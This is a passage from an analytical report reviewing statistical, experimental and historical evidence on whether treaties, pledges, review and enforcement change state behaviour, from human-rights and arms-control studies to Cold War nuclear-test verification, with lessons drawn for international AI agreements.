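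Their own solution was to try to match each of 66 countries that signed with one that did not sign but had restricted payments just as often over the previous four years and was similar in other respects. They found matches for 42 to 47 of the signatories, depending on how they filled gaps in the data. In the year after signing, the matched signatories were about 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their counterparts.

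| Estimate | Reduction in the chance of restricting payments |
|---|---|
| Raw gap between signatories and others | 50 points |
| Simmons, with controls | up to 27 points |
| von Stein's model, with no correction for selection | 16 points |
| von Stein's model, with the correction | 13 points |
| Simmons and Hopkins, matched countries, year after signing | 24 points |

The rows measure slightly different things, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the matched estimate is wide, running from 4 to 43 points. Simmons and Hopkins accept that matching can balance only what researchers have measured. Matching also changed which countries they were studying. The matched signatories had barely reduced their restrictions before signing, so the estimate probably leaves out many of the countries that liberalized early, where selection was the greatest worry. The commitment probably had some effect,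 but the data are compatible with anything from a slight effect to a large one.

### How often the methods mislead

Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, tested how easily such methods find effects that don't exist. They collected 94 statistical models from 16 published studies on subjects with little connection to trade, such as torture, literacy and whether a country has a legislature. They then added a variable to each model as a placebo, membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) or its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Chance alone should have produced nine or ten significant results at the threshold they used, but they found more than three times as many, in about 34 percent of the models.

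Trade might really affect some of these outcomes, so a second test used a treaty that regulates trade in endangered species. The rate of false positives was similarly high. In one case, joining the treaty appeared to cut the chance of political instability by 43 percent. The usual statistical remedies did not solve the problem and sometimes created new false positives.

This casts doubt on one of the more positive findings in the 2022 meta-analysis, which linked the GATT to lower rates of child labour and easier migration to new member countries. It is much easier to believe that trade agreements increase trade. Selection is less likely to explain the poor results for other treaties, because it usually makes treaties look more effective than they are. It could make a treaty look less effective if the treaty attracts governments with bad records, as Poirier and Hoffman suspect some human rights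 treaties do.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the most studied case in arms control. In 2016, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu summarized 13 quantitative studies of it. According to *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay published by the Washington think tank CSIS, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

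Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for selection in their own study and concluded that the treaty works. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* sets out their two main reasons. The treaty gives states better information about one another, which makes cheating riskier, and domestic politics helps to hold governments to it. The record seems to support them, since no country has built nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

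India, Israel and Pakistan built nuclear weapons and never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Researchers can control for military rivalries and access to sensitive technology, but they have no good measure of how much a government privately wants a bomb, which affects both whether it joins and what it does next. Few countries have ever seriously tried to build one, so there is also little data. The CSIS essay raises the possibility that statistics cannot identify the treaty's effect. That may be too pessimistic, but the existing studies are split six to seven, which gives little reason for confidence.

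### Depth and enforcement in environmental agreements

Researchers can also study enforcement by looking at when states include it in treaties. Downs and two colleagues examined 50 environmental agreements in force that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration. Five had wording too vague to classify, such as a right to take "appropriate action". The other ten referred explicitly to sanctions, fines or enforcement through domestic law.

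They then scored each agreement on how strong its enforcement was and how deep its cooperation went. The correlation between the two was 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match, so deeper agreements tended to have stronger enforcement, as the enforcement school would predict. Downs notes a similar pattern over time in trade, where governments substantially cut barriers and made violations easier to punish in the same round of negotiations that created the WTO.

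Downs calls the measure of depth "admittedly crude". It was the change in states' behaviour between the signing of an agreement and recent published accounts of its impact. This assumes that nothing would have changed without the agreement, so it would credit the Kyoto Protocol with any later fall in emissions that a recession had caused. It also measures what states did rather than what the agreement required of them.

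Even with a better measure, the correlation between deep agreements and enforcement would have two possible explanations. Penalties may make states change more, or states that already intend to make large changes may insist on penalties so that others do the same. Only the first would mean that adding penalties to a shallow agreement makes it deeper. Downs advises treating the data with "a healthy dose of skepticism".

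Researchers cannot judge how effectively a treaty is enforced by counting how often states impose penalties. If a threat works, nobody has to carry it out, so a treaty with no recorded punishments may have had very effective enforcement or none at all.

### Counting arms control agreements

Two analyses from Uppsala University in Sweden deal more directly with arms control. Both use a database of 128 agreements and came out of a two-day event in April 2026, where about 60 researchers, students and arms control professionals worked with the data. They are useful as rough descriptions, but neither estimates whether the agreements changed what states did.

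In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted the agreements, which date from 1817 to 2021, by how compliance is checked. At the top are agreements that give an independent body rights of access, followed by those under which states report on themselves, and then those that only let parties raise concerns. The largest group, nearly 40 percent of the agreements, had no oversight of any kind.

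Wan and colleagues also found that 17 agreements with independent verification date from the 1990s, none from the 2000s and two from the 2010s. One of those two, the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. They conclude that states set up verification when they trust each other and are highly vulnerable to each other. That is plausible for the end of the Cold War, but counting agreements by decade cannot test it.

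The categories also need some care. Wan and colleagues list the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) among the achievements of independent inspection, although the two superpowers used their own satellites and other national means to verify those agreements. Under the INF Treaty, each side sent its own inspectors to the other, so there was no independent body. The distinction matters for AI because watching a rival from outside, admitting its inspectors and admitting neutral ones expose very different amounts of information. Inspection can also continue without new agreements. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which dates from the 1990s, kept working throughout the 2000s.

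The second analysis, *Signed but Not Sealed* by Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, examines why states fail to ratify agreements they have signed. It compares the share of signatories that had not ratified each agreement with the agreement's number of verification mechanisms, its procedures for compliance and disputes, and whether it was bilateral or multilateral. None of these had a statistically significant relationship with failure to ratify. If anything, agreements with more verification had slightly fewer missing ratifications.

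This is only mildly encouraging for anyone who fears that inspections would deter governments. The database contains agreements that states were willing to conclude, so it may leave out the most intrusive proposals. Counting mechanisms also gives a light reporting duty the same weight as a surprise inspection. One entry, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, has no ratifications because its negotiators made it a political agreement to avoid a vote in the United States Senate.

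Andersson Sundén and colleagues think that domestic politics explains most of the gap. They point out that American ratification requires a two-thirds majority in the Senate, and that the longer a treaty waits, the more likely a new government is to have different priorities. They base this explanation on individual cases and earlier research, because their own data can't test it.

### Evidence on non-binding agreements

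Statistical work on non-binding agreements is much scarcer. One of the few direct evaluations concerns a code of practice that the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in 2010 with the support of its 193 member states. The code asked rich countries to stop actively recruiting doctors and nurses from poor countries with severe shortages of them. It was voluntary and had no penalties.

Tam, Edge and Hoffman (2016), in *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice*, surveyed people working on health recruitment in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. Eighteen of the 44 respondents were largely unaware of the code, although they worked on subjects such as health workforce planning. Most respondents reported no significant policy change as a direct result of the code. Three thought voluntary codes were an effective way to influence national policy, ten thought they were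 not, and most of the others gave lukewarm answers. Still, several found the code useful for drawing attention to the problem or defending existing agreements.

The survey is weak evidence on its own, because only about 11 percent of the 393 people Tam and colleagues invited replied, and respondents may not know why a ministry changed its rules. But other evidence is consistent with its findings. In the WHO's first round of reporting, in 2012, only 37 states said they had taken steps to implement the code. In 2013, the number of doctors trained in sub-Saharan Africa who were working in the United States was still growing by about 5 percent a year.

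Tam and colleagues contrast this with a British code from 2001, which told employers in the National Health Service (NHS) not to recruit actively from low-income countries. A recruitment agency that broke the rules could lose its right to supply staff to the NHS, the country's largest employer. Between 2003 and 2007, the share of new doctors who had trained abroad fell from about 75 to 45 percent, though Tam and colleagues caution that the code may not have been the main cause. They also favour bilateral agreements, partly because of their "binding nature". In one such agreement, Britain agreed not to recruit from rural China.

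Legal force may explain little of this contrast. The British code was a domestic policy, not a treaty, and the deal with China was a memorandum of understanding, a form that governments often choose because it is not legally binding. Both were more specific than the WHO code, and the British one had a penalty that agencies would notice. The contrast suggests that precision and consequences matter, but it does not show that a treaty would have done better than a pledge with the same terms.

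Very few studies compare binding treaties with non-binding pledges. Simmons compared governments that had accepted a legal obligation with those that had not, rather than with those that had publicly pledged the same policy without legal force. Studies of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can't make the comparison because the treaty has no non-binding equivalent. When Hoffman and colleagues planned their review, they found surprisingly little synthesized evidence on whether international laws were better than the alternatives, and the review mostly tested whether treaties had effects, not whether pledges would have done as well. A clean test would randomly assign each state either a treaty or a pledge with identical wording and monitoring, but Hoffman and colleagues observe that no government would agree to have its treaties assigned at random.

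## Experiments on pledges, communication and enforcement

Because researchers can't randomize treaties, they randomize the rules of games that people play for money. In a public-goods game, each player decides how much to pay towards something that benefits the whole group. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) let players in groups of ten buy poker chips. A cheap chip cost its buyer 10 cents and paid 5 cents to every player, including the buyer. If all ten players bought their full ten cheap chips, each would spend €1 and receive €5, a profit of €4. But a player who bought none while the others bought all of theirs would make a profit of €4.50.

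The players stand for states, and the chips stand for costly restraint, such as cutting emissions or training fewer frontier models. Everyone shares the benefit, and nobody can force a state to contribute. Researchers can add a discussion, a non-binding pledge or a fine, and measure how much more the players contribute.

### Talk and fines

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, compared communication alone, punishment alone and both together. In each round, players divided tokens between a shared resource, similar to a fishery, and a safe alternative that paid 5 cents a token. Heavy use of the resource reduced everyone's returns from it, yet each player had a reason to take too much. Ostrom (1998), summarizing this line of research in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, reports that players who had 10 tokens each and could not talk earned 37 percent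 of the maximum available. With 25 tokens each, they could do more damage and ended slightly below zero.

Both talk and fines changed players' behaviour, although standard game theory predicts that neither will help. According to the theory, an unenforced promise does not change the payoffs, and selfish players will leave the fining to others because they must pay a fee to fine someone. When groups met face to face before each round, those with 10 tokens earned close to 100 percent of the maximum, and players broke the agreement in only 19 of 368 decisions. The differences between the rules were clearer in the harder game, with 25 tokens.

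| Rules in the 25-token game | Share of maximum earnings |
|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | −3% |
| Talk before every round | 62% |
| Fines only | 39%, but fees and fines wiped out the gain |
| One discussion, then fines | 85%, or 69% after fees and fines |
| Groups that agreed on their own limits and fines | 93% |
| Groups that had that option but reached no agreement | 56% |

Communication worked partly by shaming players who broke agreements. Players saw only the group's total after each round, so they knew that someone had cheated but not who. Remarks such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" were often enough to make the offender comply again. Fines without prior discussion were less useful, and some fined players took revenge on people they suspected of fining them.

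The 93 percent figure may overstate the case for treaties with built-in penalties because of the same selection effect. It comes from four groups of experienced players who had managed to agree, and the two groups that failed to agree might have done badly under any rules. Comparing fines alone with fines after one discussion avoids this problem, since the players did not choose which rules they got. Adding the discussion raised the group's gain from nothing to 69 percent of the maximum. In a later experiment by Ostrom and others, described in *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010), talking also did more than penalties.

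### Known and uncertain thresholds

Some dangers may have a threshold beyond which disaster follows. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, studied non-binding pledges in a game with such a threshold. Groups of six had ten rounds to collect a fixed sum, and if they fell short, they faced a 50 percent chance of losing all their remaining money. In some groups, the software made three players pay the maximum for the first three rounds while the other three paid nothing, which left half the group poor and half rich. Inequality made groups less likely to reach the target, because the rich players went on paying much less than the poor ones.

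Players in other groups could announce in rounds 4 and 7 how much they meant to give by the end. These pledges greatly improved their groups' chances of success. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) explains that rich players used the pledges to show that they would make up for what poor players could not afford, and that the poor players believed them.

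Everyone in that game knew the target exactly. In a 2012 experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the threshold lay, while uncertainty about the severity of the disaster made no difference. Their 2014 experiment varied the uncertainty about the threshold in steps. On average, a group of ten needed 150 chips to avoid a disaster that would cost each player €15. The group could buy only 100 cheap chips, so it also needed expensive ones, which cost €1 each. Each player first proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, neither of which was binding, and then decided how much to contribute.

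An expensive chip returns 5 cents to its buyer, so its net cost is 95 cents. Suppose the threshold could be anywhere in a range *w* chips wide, with every value equally likely. Within that range, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by 1/*w*, which is worth €15/*w* to the buyer. Buying it therefore pays if

15/*w* ≥ 0.95, or *w* ≤ 15.8

If the threshold is between 145 and 155, *w* is 10 and the chip is worth €1.50 to its buyer. Each player does best to contribute a fair share if the others do, so the game is a coordination problem. If the threshold is between 140 and 160, *w* is 20 and the chip is worth only €0.75 to its buyer. It is still worth €7.50 to the group, but the buyer loses money, so the game is again a prisoner's dilemma.

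The 500 students who took part behaved much as the calculation predicts. Each version of the game had ten groups.

| Threshold, in chips | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | None | 18% |

In the 145–155 version, the other six groups still had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping. Pledges were not binding in any version, and how often players kept them depended largely on whether doing so was in their interest. In the widest range, most players gave either nothing or ten chips, the number they could buy cheaply. This fits the enforcement school's view that states keep promises that require little of them. However, every version included pledges, so the experiment cannot show how much difference they made.

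Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether giving a group better information halfway through the game could help it avoid a loss. They divided 240 players into groups of six. Each player had $40 to spend over ten rounds and would lose 90 percent of what remained if the group missed its target. Groups that knew the target was $120 had on average a 90 percent chance of avoiding that loss. When the target could be anything from $0 to $240, the chance was 42 percent, so uncertainty did less harm than in Barrett and Dannenberg's single-round game.

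Two more sets of groups started with the wide range and received an unexpected warning before round 6. When the warning narrowed the range to $84–156, their chance was 38 percent. When it narrowed the range to $108–132, their chance was 61 percent, but with only ten groups in each version, the improvement over 42 percent was not statistically significant. Even with the more precise warning, only two of the ten groups gave the $132 ($22 a player) that would have guaranteed safety.

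### Could shared science do the same for AI?

These results suggest that technical exchange could reduce the need for enforcement. If scientists from rival states could establish where the danger from AI begins, each government might hold back out of self-interest as long as it expected the others to do so. But nobody knows how much compute or capability would make a model impossible to control, or even whether there is a single threshold. Moderate scientific progress might not help much, since the wider of the two warnings removed 70 percent of the uncertainty without improving the outcome.

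Players can tolerate more uncertainty when the stakes are higher, though. In Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, the widest tolerable range is the loss from disaster divided by the net cost of another chip. If disaster had cost each player €100 instead of €15, the range could have been as wide as 105, and players would still have faced a coordination problem with a threshold anywhere between 100 and 200. This is an extrapolation from the formula, not an experimental result, but it suggests that governments might hold back despite deep uncertainty if they feared an AI catastrophe enough. An exchange that convinced them of the scale of the danger, or made precautions cheaper, could help even if it never located the threshold.

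AI also differs from the games in ways that make cooperation harder. Contributions in the games add up, so generous players can compensate for one who gives little, whereas a single reckless developer might be enough to cause an AI disaster. Players who held back gained only the money they saved, but a state that pushes ahead with AI may gain power over its rivals. The players also believed what the experimenter told them about the threshold, while a government may suspect a rival of exaggerating a danger to slow it down. This is a good argument for joint testing of AI models, since each side is more likely to trust results it helped produce.

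Better knowledge could also weaken restraint. If scientists agreed that the threshold was far away, governments would have less reason to slow down until they got close to it.

### Pledge and review

If the threshold stays uncertain, pressure from other governments might make up for the missing incentive. The Paris Agreement on climate change relies partly on such pressure. Each country decides what to pledge, and a review process tracks its progress. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested a simplified version of this system with 195 students in groups of five.

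Each student had five chips worth 10 cents and fifteen worth €1. A group that gave 50 or fewer of its 100 chips was certain to suffer a disaster that cost each member €20. Above 50, the risk fell steadily, reaching zero if the group gave everything. Each student would finish with €24 if everyone gave all their chips, and €14.50 if nobody gave any. But the group had only 25 of the 10-cent chips, so it could not lower the risk without giving €1 chips, and each €1 chip brought the student who gave it at most 45 cents, whatever the others did.

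Players chose a group target, pledged individual amounts and then contributed in two stages. One version had no review. In the other three, players graded one another on the German school scale, from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), after the pledges, between the two contribution stages or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

Review tended to raise targets and pledges, but contributions barely changed when the grading came before the final stage. With grading at the end, contributions were 19 percent higher than without review, and the average risk of disaster fell from 84 to 62 percent. That difference was borderline statistically significant. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that review is more likely to change what people promise than what they give. This is a fair reading, but with only nine or ten groups in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a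 moderate effect. A 22-point fall in the risk of disaster would also be well worth having. Some other laboratory versions of pledge and review have produced clearer gains.

The grades suggest that a review is most useful once contributions are visible. Before anyone had contributed, players gave better grades to those who pledged more. By the end, they could see who had fallen short, so if two players had contributed the same amount, they gave the worse grade to the one who had pledged more. A review of AI pledges that looked only at the pledges would reward ambitious wording.

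Free riders also led other players to give less. In the six groups that gave 50 chips or fewer, an average of 1.66 players per group contributed almost nothing in the first stage, and others responded by giving less in the second. The eleven most successful groups had one such player in total.

### Public reactions to a broken treaty

None of these games tested legal obligation. Survey experiments can test it by describing a policy, telling some randomly chosen respondents that it would break international law, and comparing their support for it with the other respondents'. The results matter because many theories hold that international law works through voters, as Chilton and Linos explain in *Preferences and Compliance with International Law*. If voters want their government to keep its treaties, leaders have a reason to keep them.

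Michael Tomz ran an influential early test in 2008 with British members of parliament as well as ordinary citizens, and found more opposition to policies that would violate international law. *Public Preferences for International Law*, a study of Japanese opinion, cites later work by Tingley and Tomz showing that Americans are more likely to support trade sanctions against countries that violate international environmental law. The evidence about war is less clear. In *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, Chilton found only qualified support for the idea that democracies obey the laws of war when they expect the other side to do the same.

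Governments can also reduce some of the public backlash against breaking rules by how they respond. *Strategies of Contestation* reports this effect in an experiment on violations of rules about torture, trade and chemical weapons, but the foreign policy views of leaders' own supporters limited which excuses would work.

These experiments usually compare a policy described as breaking the law with the same policy described without mentioning the law. Like most of the statistical studies, they therefore do not show that a treaty matters more than a political pledge. Voters might also want their government to keep a pledge.

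Researchers have mostly asked people which AI rules they would like, and have paid little attention to how they would react if a government broke them. Respondents in a seven-country survey experiment generally preferred international to national regulation of AI, and safety to innovation. Respondents to an American survey, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, thought it very important for the United States to dominate AI, but preferred to have multinational and public-private partnerships oversee it. The University of Maryland showed Americans arguments for and against a treaty that would ban lethal autonomous weapons and have an international agency enforce the ban. 74 percent were in favour, down from 81 percent in 2024.

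Such support may be hard to increase with a few sentences of persuasion. In an early experiment on an AI arms race with China, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* found that most messages hardly changed Americans' preferences. One message, however, led to a 27 percent drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI.

### From students to governments

A laboratory experiment can compare what people do with and without a review, but Barrett and Dannenberg accept that it cannot predict what will happen after the Paris Agreement. The direction of an effect is therefore more likely to carry over to governments than its size, and even the direction could change if the game leaves out something important.

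Verification is one such omission. In the pledge-and-review game, the computer showed everyone exactly what each player had given, at no cost and with no risk of revealing secrets. Countries' climate pledges are already hard to compare because governments express them in different units, and hidden AI training would be even harder to judge. On the other hand, free riding generally gets worse as groups grow, and an AI agreement might need fewer members than a climate agreement because few states can train frontier models.

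Most of the players were anonymous strangers who would never deal with one another again. Governments meet for decades and can retaliate in other areas, as Washington did when it tied arms talks to the Krasnoyarsk radar, so they may have stronger reasons to keep a promise than students playing for €20. But Ostrom's groups began without years of hostility, and the people who made the promises had to keep them themselves. A diplomat who builds trust with a foreign counterpart still has to persuade ministers and generals who took no part in the talks.

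The survey evidence is most relevant to democracies, where voters can remove a leader who breaks a treaty. China has no competitive national elections, so public disapproval would probably restrain the US and Chinese governments to different degrees.

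## Technical exchanges between rival states before AI

Rival governments, unlike the players in these games, have no trusted experimenter to tell them the facts, so their scientists may have to establish the facts together. The longest such attempt concerned nuclear tests. In 1958, American and Soviet scientists began discussing how to detect secret tests, and in 1990 their governments ratified a limit on underground explosions, with detailed rules for verifying compliance.

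### The 1958 Conference of Experts

In the mid-1950s, fallout from atmospheric nuclear tests led to calls for a ban. The United States wanted a monitoring system before any agreement, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that scientists study monitoring, calling such studies "necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that Soviet officials took this to mean a treaty would follow. The Americans meant that the scientists would find out whether a treaty was feasible. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at first objected that a test ban was a political matter, not a scientific one, but he accepted the talks in May.

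Experts from eight countries met in Geneva that July and August. They soon agreed that monitors could detect explosions in the air and the oceans. Underground tests were harder, because the only signals that reach distant stations are seismic waves, and earthquakes produce those too. The experts accepted one way of telling the two apart. An explosion pushes the ground outwards on all sides, so every distant station should first record an upward movement, whereas an earthquake makes the ground move down first at some stations. They had data from a single underground nuclear test, an American explosion of 1.7 kilotons called Rainier. (One kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.)

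The size of the network depended on how small an explosion it had to identify. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 to identify 90 percent of events as strong as a one-kiloton explosion. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 land posts and ten ships. Its designer expected this network to identify 90 percent of events at 5 kilotons or more.

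Diplomats now had a joint finding from both sides' experts that a workable control system was possible. The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to negotiate on the basis of its report, and the nuclear powers soon stopped testing for a time. But the experts had left open the important question of what would trigger the inspections needed when the network could not identify an event. There would be perhaps 20 such events a year by the Soviet estimate and 100 by the American one. The Western delegates wanted every such event inspected, while the Soviet delegates wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

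### How the experts came to disagree

New data soon undermined the agreement. After American underground tests in October 1958, American seismologists concluded that the proposed network would be reliable only down to about 20 kilotons, not 5. Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, also calculated that a country could muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a large cavity, which might weaken the seismic signal by a factor of 300.

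The scientists met again in November and December 1959 and argued about instruments, statistics and Latter's theory. The dispute, as described by Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, included the relation between an explosion's yield in kilotons, Y, and its seismic magnitude, M:

American scientists: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet scientists: M = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y

The two formulas agree at about 45 kilotons but diverge for small explosions. At one kiloton, where log Y is zero, they give magnitudes of 3.65 and 4.2. A weaker signal is harder to pick out because many more earthquakes are at least that strong. The American scientists estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year would be stronger than a one-kiloton test, while the Soviet scientists' final figure was 3,000.

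Part of the difference came from the choice of data. The Soviet scientists left out stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, where the Earth's structure weakens the waves. The Americans used every reading and accused their counterparts of distorting the numbers. Barth found no sign in the American instructions that officials had told their scientists to disagree, and no evidence that the Soviet scientists doubted their own arguments. The American team included both supporters and opponents of a test ban, yet every scientist on both sides took his own country's position.

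Later measurements put the truth somewhere between them. According to formulas that Richards and Zavales quote, a typical one-kiloton explosion in Nevada has a magnitude of 3.92, about midway between the two estimates. At the main Soviet test site it would be 4.45, higher than even the Soviet scientists had claimed for the American tests. The comparison is rough because the two sides also disagreed about magnitude scales. American fears that earthquakes would be confused with explosions turned out to be greatly exaggerated. In 1959 the Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the number was about zero. One Soviet scientist had suggested that a cavity might strengthen the signal, but experiments with chemical explosives later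 showed that Latter was right that it weakens the signal, though wrong about how much.

The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, space and under water, but not underground. Richards and Zavales think the perceived weakness of seismic monitoring did much to prevent a complete ban, even though the American, Soviet and British leaders apparently favoured one. By early 1963, Washington was asking for eight to ten inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev was offering two or three. Over the three decades after the treaty, the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

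The dispute benefited seismology, as the US Defense Department increased government funding for the field more than thirtyfold. By the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard that American officials had wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the network proposed in Geneva. According to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, researchers later compared the records of a large Norwegian seismic station with American and Soviet test records and found that the station had detected every test. But governments did not agree on a complete ban until the 1990s, a quarter of a century after scientists had solved much of the monitoring problem.

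### The Group of Scientific Experts

After another meeting of experts in 1973, two researchers at Sweden's defence research establishment, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that occasional meetings would not lead to concrete results. With support from Sweden and other governments, the disarmament conference in Geneva created a standing Group of Scientific Experts in July 1976. The group had to specify a worldwide network of seismic stations, a way for them to exchange data, and centres to analyse the results, but its members did not have to agree on whether a test ban was desirable. American, Soviet and Indian scientists took part from the early sessions, and a Chinese scientist attended by 1986. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) recounts the group's history from the point of view of an Italian member.

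Slow communications limited what the group could test at first. The telex links of the 1970s carried about 80 bits per second, far too little for full seismic recordings, so the group divided the data into two levels. Each station would routinely report a few measurements of every signal, such as its arrival time and strength, and send the full recording only when someone asked for it, usually because an event looked interesting.

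| Trial | What the group tested |
|---|---|
| 1984 | Exchange of short reports, mostly over the world weather service's communication links |
| 1991 | Short reports and full recordings, with analysis at centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia |
| 1995–2000 | Continuous operation of one prototype centre in Arlington, with more than 50 countries taking part |

These trials settled practical questions that negotiation could not have settled, such as which measurements to send and whether centres in different countries could turn them into a usable list of events. The scientists mostly practised on earthquakes, so no government had to reveal anything about its weapons. The group had long mandates and chose its own leaders, which helped it continue through some of the worst years of the Cold War.

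When governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, they already had a working design for its seismic network. The prototype centre's staff finished handing over its software to the treaty's data centre in Vienna in 2002. The treaty is still not in force because some of the states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it, according to *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a page by NORSAR, the Norwegian institute that runs the seismic station mentioned above. The network operates anyway. NORSAR counts only ten tests since 1996, but the treaty is not the only reason for the low number, because the Soviet Union had held its last test in 1990 and the US Congress had imposed a moratorium in 1992.

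### The stations near Semipalatinsk

Meanwhile, the United States and the Soviet Union had a narrower dispute over the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Both governments said they were observing it, but the US Senate had not consented to ratification. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes how American officials repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations during the 1980s.

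The accusations depended on geology. Hot rock beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves, while the rock beneath the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, transmits them well. A Soviet explosion therefore looks larger than an American one of the same yield. The published formulas for the two sites show how much this matters:

Nevada: M = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Semipalatinsk: M = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

A Soviet test at the legal limit of 150 kilotons would have a seismic magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst using the Nevada formula would estimate its yield at about 465 kilotons, three times the limit. American analysts knew they needed a correction, but in 1977 a government review panel recommended only about half the correction supported by the data, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. Half the correction would still give an estimate of about 265 kilotons here. A lawful test could therefore look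 like a serious breach, although these figures are only illustrative because the official American formula was secret.

The treaty provided for an exchange of data that would have solved much of the problem. Each side was to give the other the yields of two past tests in each geologically distinct testing area, but only upon ratification. The data would have improved American measurements of Soviet tests, but some American senators did not want to ratify the treaty until they were confident that the United States could measure those tests. The two sides did not exchange the data until June 1988.

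Officials also misdescribed the uncertainty to Congress. They said a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300. On the assumptions they were using, the chance that a 300-kiloton explosion would measure 150 or less was under 1 in 40. A government considering cheating also risked an error that would make its test look larger than it was. Seismologists could have narrowed the uncertainty by combining different kinds of seismic wave. If each of *n* independent methods is accurate to within a factor of 2, the combination is accurate to within a factor of 2^(1/√n), which is about 1.6 for two methods and 1.5 for three. Seismologists wanted stations inside the Soviet Union because the additional waves were easier to record there.

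In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install the first three seismic stations around the Soviet nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk. The plan also included three matching stations near the American test site in Nevada. According to *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021), American foundations quickly provided $1 million. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987), the scientists' own report, dates the first station to 9 July 1986. Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, had suspended Soviet tests in August 1985, so at first there were no nuclear explosions to measure. In September 1987 the American and Soviet scientists set off three large chemical explosions in the area instead.

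Soviet negotiators had been willing to accept some monitoring inside the country before the stations were set up, so the physicist von Hippel (2013), who was involved in these contacts, overstates the change in believing that the stations ended Soviet opposition to it. The negotiators had offered to accept three automatic stations in the early 1960s, and in 1979 they agreed to an American proposal for a station at Obninsk, near Moscow. The United States then backed out because it would not export the equipment after the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan. In 1986, however, foreign instruments actually arrived, and they stood close to the test site.

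Von Hippel also credits the project with prompting the US House of Representatives to vote in August 1986 for an American moratorium. But the White House declined to join the Soviet moratorium and rejected a proposal in Congress to have the US Geological Survey install 12 more stations. At about the same time, a Defense Department official complained that seismologists had "no hard data" on Soviet tests.

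### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration preferred to measure the yield of nuclear tests with a method called CORRTEX. Before a test, technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. For a 150-kiloton test, a one-metre error in the distance between the bomb and the cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

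At a summit in December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to test methods of measuring nuclear explosions at each other's sites. Specialists from both countries watched an explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and another at Semipalatinsk on 14 September, and each side measured the other's explosion. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, this was the first time that scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories had met and worked together.

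The Nevada result was embarrassing for Washington. CORRTEX reportedly measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while the Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured it at 140. CORRTEX was supposed to be accurate to within about 30 percent, so a true yield of 140 kilotons could easily have produced the higher readings. One explosion cannot show which method is better, but the result was consistent with a 1988 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which found that CORRTEX would not be significantly more accurate than well-calibrated seismic measurements. After the second explosion, the White House nevertheless described CORRTEX as effective and unintrusive, and urged the Soviet Union to accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988).

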